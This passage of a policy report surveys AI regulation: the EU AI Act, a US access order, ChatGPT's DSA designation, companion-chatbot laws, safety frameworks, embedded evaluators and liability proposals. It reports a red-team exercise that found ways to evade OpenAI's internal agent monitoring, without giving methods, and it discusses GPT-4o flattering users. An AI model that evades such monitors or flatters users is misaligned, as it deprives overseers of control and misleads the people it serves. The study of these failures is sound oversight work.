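The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and much larger fines. A fine of 3 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2026 would be about $1.2 billion. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models apply only once a model is placed on the EU market, and it generally exempts research, testing and development before then. Its preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

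A developer might find it hard to rely on that exception if it used an unreleased model to write the code for a product sold in Europe, but it would have a better case if it used the model only for research. The Act therefore applies more clearly to Apertus, which anyone in Europe can download, than to a far stronger model that an American lab uses only internally.

#### The American access arrangement

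The federal government chose a trigger closer to the danger itself, a model's hacking ability. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

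The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

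The government reportedly finalised its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". In mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. The secrecy has some justification, because developers could train their models for a public hacking test and the test might also help attackers. But secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic had more to do with the company's dispute with the administration over military use than with the model, though there is no public proof of that motive.

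Each trigger has a different weakness. A developer knows in advance how much computing power it will use, but better methods can produce a dangerous model with less. A revenue threshold is easy to check but misses labs funded by investors. Capability is closest to the risk, but measuring it requires running the model, and the tests can go wrong. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, and its preamble states that smaller developers' models may become dangerous too.

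Congress could replace many of these rules. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The state laws don't give officials that power to block models. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their rules on internal use, officials would know less about labs than they do now.

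### Product rules

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (strictest tier) | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to children, health and elections; undergo audits; give researchers data | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | For ChatGPT, January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Offering a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs | Have a plan for suicidal users; remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine | Users who suffer harm can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater | January 1, 2026 |
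| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Do not mislead consumers or cause them serious, avoidable harm | Mainly orders to change; fines for breaking certain rules or earlier orders | Long in force |
| Product liability | A defective product that injures someone | Design the product with reasonable safety and warn of its dangers | Compensation | Long in force; new EU rules cover software released after December 9, 2026 |
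| EU ban on nudification apps | AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Do not offer or use it | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | December 2, 2026 |

#### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses, including those to children and to users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The maximum fine is 6% of annual turnover (EMARKETER, *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*), which would be about $2.4 billion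 at OpenAI's August run rate.

ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is based on its search function, which 159.1 million people in the EU use each month. Many conversations, including those most likely to make someone dependent or delusional, involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ordinary chat could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, though this remains unsettled. If they are right, approved researchers could request data on how the chatbot affects its users, which would help reduce the uncertainty about causes that limits most research on chatbots and mental health. The designation will also require OpenAI to publish a record of its advertisements.

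The user threshold applies to nonprofits as well as companies. The Commission put Wikipedia in the tier above that threshold in 2023, so a charity with a billion chatbot users would face the same duties as OpenAI.

#### Companion laws, regulators and courts

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) surveys the more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, including SB 243. SB 243 applies to companies of any size and lets users sue. An early draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. The final law addresses some of the worst results of designing for engagement but mostly doesn't regulate the design itself. New York has a similar law on companion chatbots, with fines of up to $15,000 a day.

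In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry was a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's authority covers organisations that work for their own or their members' profit, so it generally could not order a genuine charity to answer the same questions.

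Product liability lets an injured person sue over a bad design or a missing warning. Lawyers had long disputed whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI decided that the app was a product insofar as her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The case settled before a higher court reviewed that decision, so other judges may disagree.

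Europe has settled more of this by legislation. Its new directive treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that the software was defective but not that the company was careless. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so here the law does depend on whether the developer is doing business.

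### Voluntary frameworks and embedded assessors

Many of the rules for frontier developers are still promises the companies made themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. State law now makes parts of these frameworks mandatory, but the companies still decide most of their content.

OpenAI's framework shows how much that choice can matter. Its first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, saying it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Nine days after the removal, OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former government technologists, lists the removal among several steps that worried safety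 experts shortly before the update.

The removal probably did not cause the failure. The old category covered a model's ability to change people's beliefs on a very large scale, and a test for that might not have caught a chatbot that praised every user's business plan. Still, OpenAI removed a risk closely related to its most popular product from the framework that could delay a release. It has partly taken the risk up again in Europe by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess.

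SB 53 improves on companies' promises to publish safety reports by setting a deadline. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 before publishing the safety report. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

Companies have also begun to let outsiders work inside their labs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed range of work. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

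Such access can uncover problems that no public test would. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways to evade it, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they started work. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

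Comparing METR's staff at Anthropic to bank examiners overstates their independence. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see documents but may never learn as much as someone who works beside the researchers. A regulator with embedded staff could have both the legal right and the close access, but none of the American AI laws in force provides for one.

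### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four cases, as they will stand once the new duties begin in January 2027.

| Case | Main rules that apply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A popular chatbot starts flattering its users | Digital Services Act, at least for search; EU code of practice; product liability if someone is injured | No American rule requires a test for flattery before release |
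| A small firm's companion app makes users feel guilty for leaving | SB 243 and New York's companion law; FTC; product liability | California does not ban the tactic, and the firm may be unable to pay victims |
| An image tool on a social network undresses real people | Digital Services Act; EU nudification ban; US law on removing intimate images | American federal law acts mainly after someone has published the image |
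| A developer uses a strong model only internally | California's and New York's frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | No official can order the developer to stop, and a lab with little revenue avoids most duties |

SB 53 might have required OpenAI to publish a report on the model modified by the flattering update, but that report would have covered catastrophic risks. The FTC could argue that OpenAI deceived consumers by publishing guidelines against sycophancy in its models without testing for it before release. That would be an ambitious case, since OpenAI could reply that the guidelines describe an aim, not a guarantee. SB 243 might apply if a court decided that a general chatbot like ChatGPT can meet a user's social needs, but its duties concern suicide and children, not flattery.

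The small companion firm would fall below every computing and revenue threshold, and probably below the Digital Services Act's threshold for users. If it built its app on another company's model, most of the AI Act's duties for that model would apply to the supplier. The Act does ban manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, but a regulator would have to show that a guilt-inducing goodbye was likely to cause such harm. Lawsuits against the firm are more promising if it can afford to pay.

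Regulators are best prepared for the image tool, partly because they had already seen the problem with Grok. X has been in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act since 2023. How the nudification ban applies to a general image tool will probably depend on what the company did to block such images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing these images a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Neither law can do much about a program someone has already downloaded.

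Internal models are harder for rules to reach. Anthropic kept its "Model 2" inside the company, so the federal access arrangement would not have required anything even if it had been mandatory, because it applies only when a model is released to partners. California could receive a confidential summary of the risks, but the public knew about the model only because Anthropic chose to describe it. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside that group who noticed something alarming would have to rely on more general laws.

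### Changing what companies gain

Most of these rules do little to change companies' incentives. Tsoy finds that minimum safety requirements raise investment in safety, but that strict ones cut profits and may slow adoption or drive a provider out of the market. Some proposals try to change the incentives more directly.

#### Disclosing what a product is built to maximise

*To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly et al., 2024) argues that society can often predict what a company will do for profit, even though it can rarely predict what a new technology will do. The paper calls for companies to disclose how they make money and which operating measures they use, such as how many advertisements they show. It suggests that Facebook might have found it harder to exploit its users' data if it had been required to disclose this information.

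Their main evidence comes from their study of Amazon's search results. The sponsored products that people clicked most were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research drew too much from limited data and that the company clearly marks advertisements. Amazon has a point about the data, but users may keep trusting the top results even when those results are labeled as advertisements.

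For a chatbot, disclosure could include the reward signals used in training, the metrics used to decide A/B tests, and managers' targets. The public would then have known in April 2025 that OpenAI chose the new version of ChatGPT partly on daily return rates. Disclosure would also help outsiders check fixes. Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes for sycophancy and had not arranged independent verification.

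The best objection is that companies would disclose harmless-sounding measures. "Long-term satisfaction" sounds better than "daily active users", but a model can raise both by flattering people. A company could also officially follow one measure while its managers quietly rewarded another. Auditors with access to internal records could catch some of this. Disclosure would do little about a lab's model that has no users, because the danger may come from the model's capabilities rather than from what the company is trying to sell.

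#### Strict liability with insurance

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI does even if it took reasonable care. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed this for dangerous AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), together with compulsory insurance and extra damages for near misses. Suppose an accident does $100 million of harm and shows that the developer had run a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster. A court could add another $100 million in damages to cover the expected cost of that disaster, even though it hadn't happened.

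Mandatory insurance addresses the problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. In the earlier example, a company worth $10 billion refused a $1 billion precaution because it expected to save only $50 million in damages. If the law required the company to buy $200 billion of cover, the precaution would save its insurer $1 billion on average by halving the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. An insurer that could verify the precaution could lower the premium by about that much, and the company would then gain from taking it. This kind of liability would apply to accidents at nonprofit labs as well as to harm from companies' products.

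However, compulsory insurance requires insurers who are willing to sell it. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Even American nuclear plants, with decades of records, have a combined pool of only about $16 billion for accidents, and the law limits what they owe beyond it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A compulsory scheme might therefore need the government to cover the largest losses, and if the government charged too little for that cover, developers would again be taking risks without paying for them. Gan's model also suggests that making developers pay for harm would still leave much of the danger that comes from racing for a prize.

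#### Public development

A government could also pay for AI that does not have to earn money. SB 53 includes a small step in this direction, a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, ideally within the University of California. A consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts is to design it and estimate its cost, but only if the state funds that work.

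Public funding would be most useful where a company could capture little of the value, as with outbreak detection or advice in languages with few speakers. It could also pay for safety research that rival companies would otherwise each have to fund. None of this requires a frontier model, as Apertus shows.

Cost is the obvious obstacle to a public lab at the frontier. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is more than five times the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation. The stronger objection is that a public lab might join the race instead of calming it. It could hurry for reasons of its own, such as national prestige or military advantage, and its models could escape or be stolen like any other lab's. New York's law would not apply to a government-owned lab, so a government that wanted a safer alternative to commercial labs would first have to write rules for its own lab.
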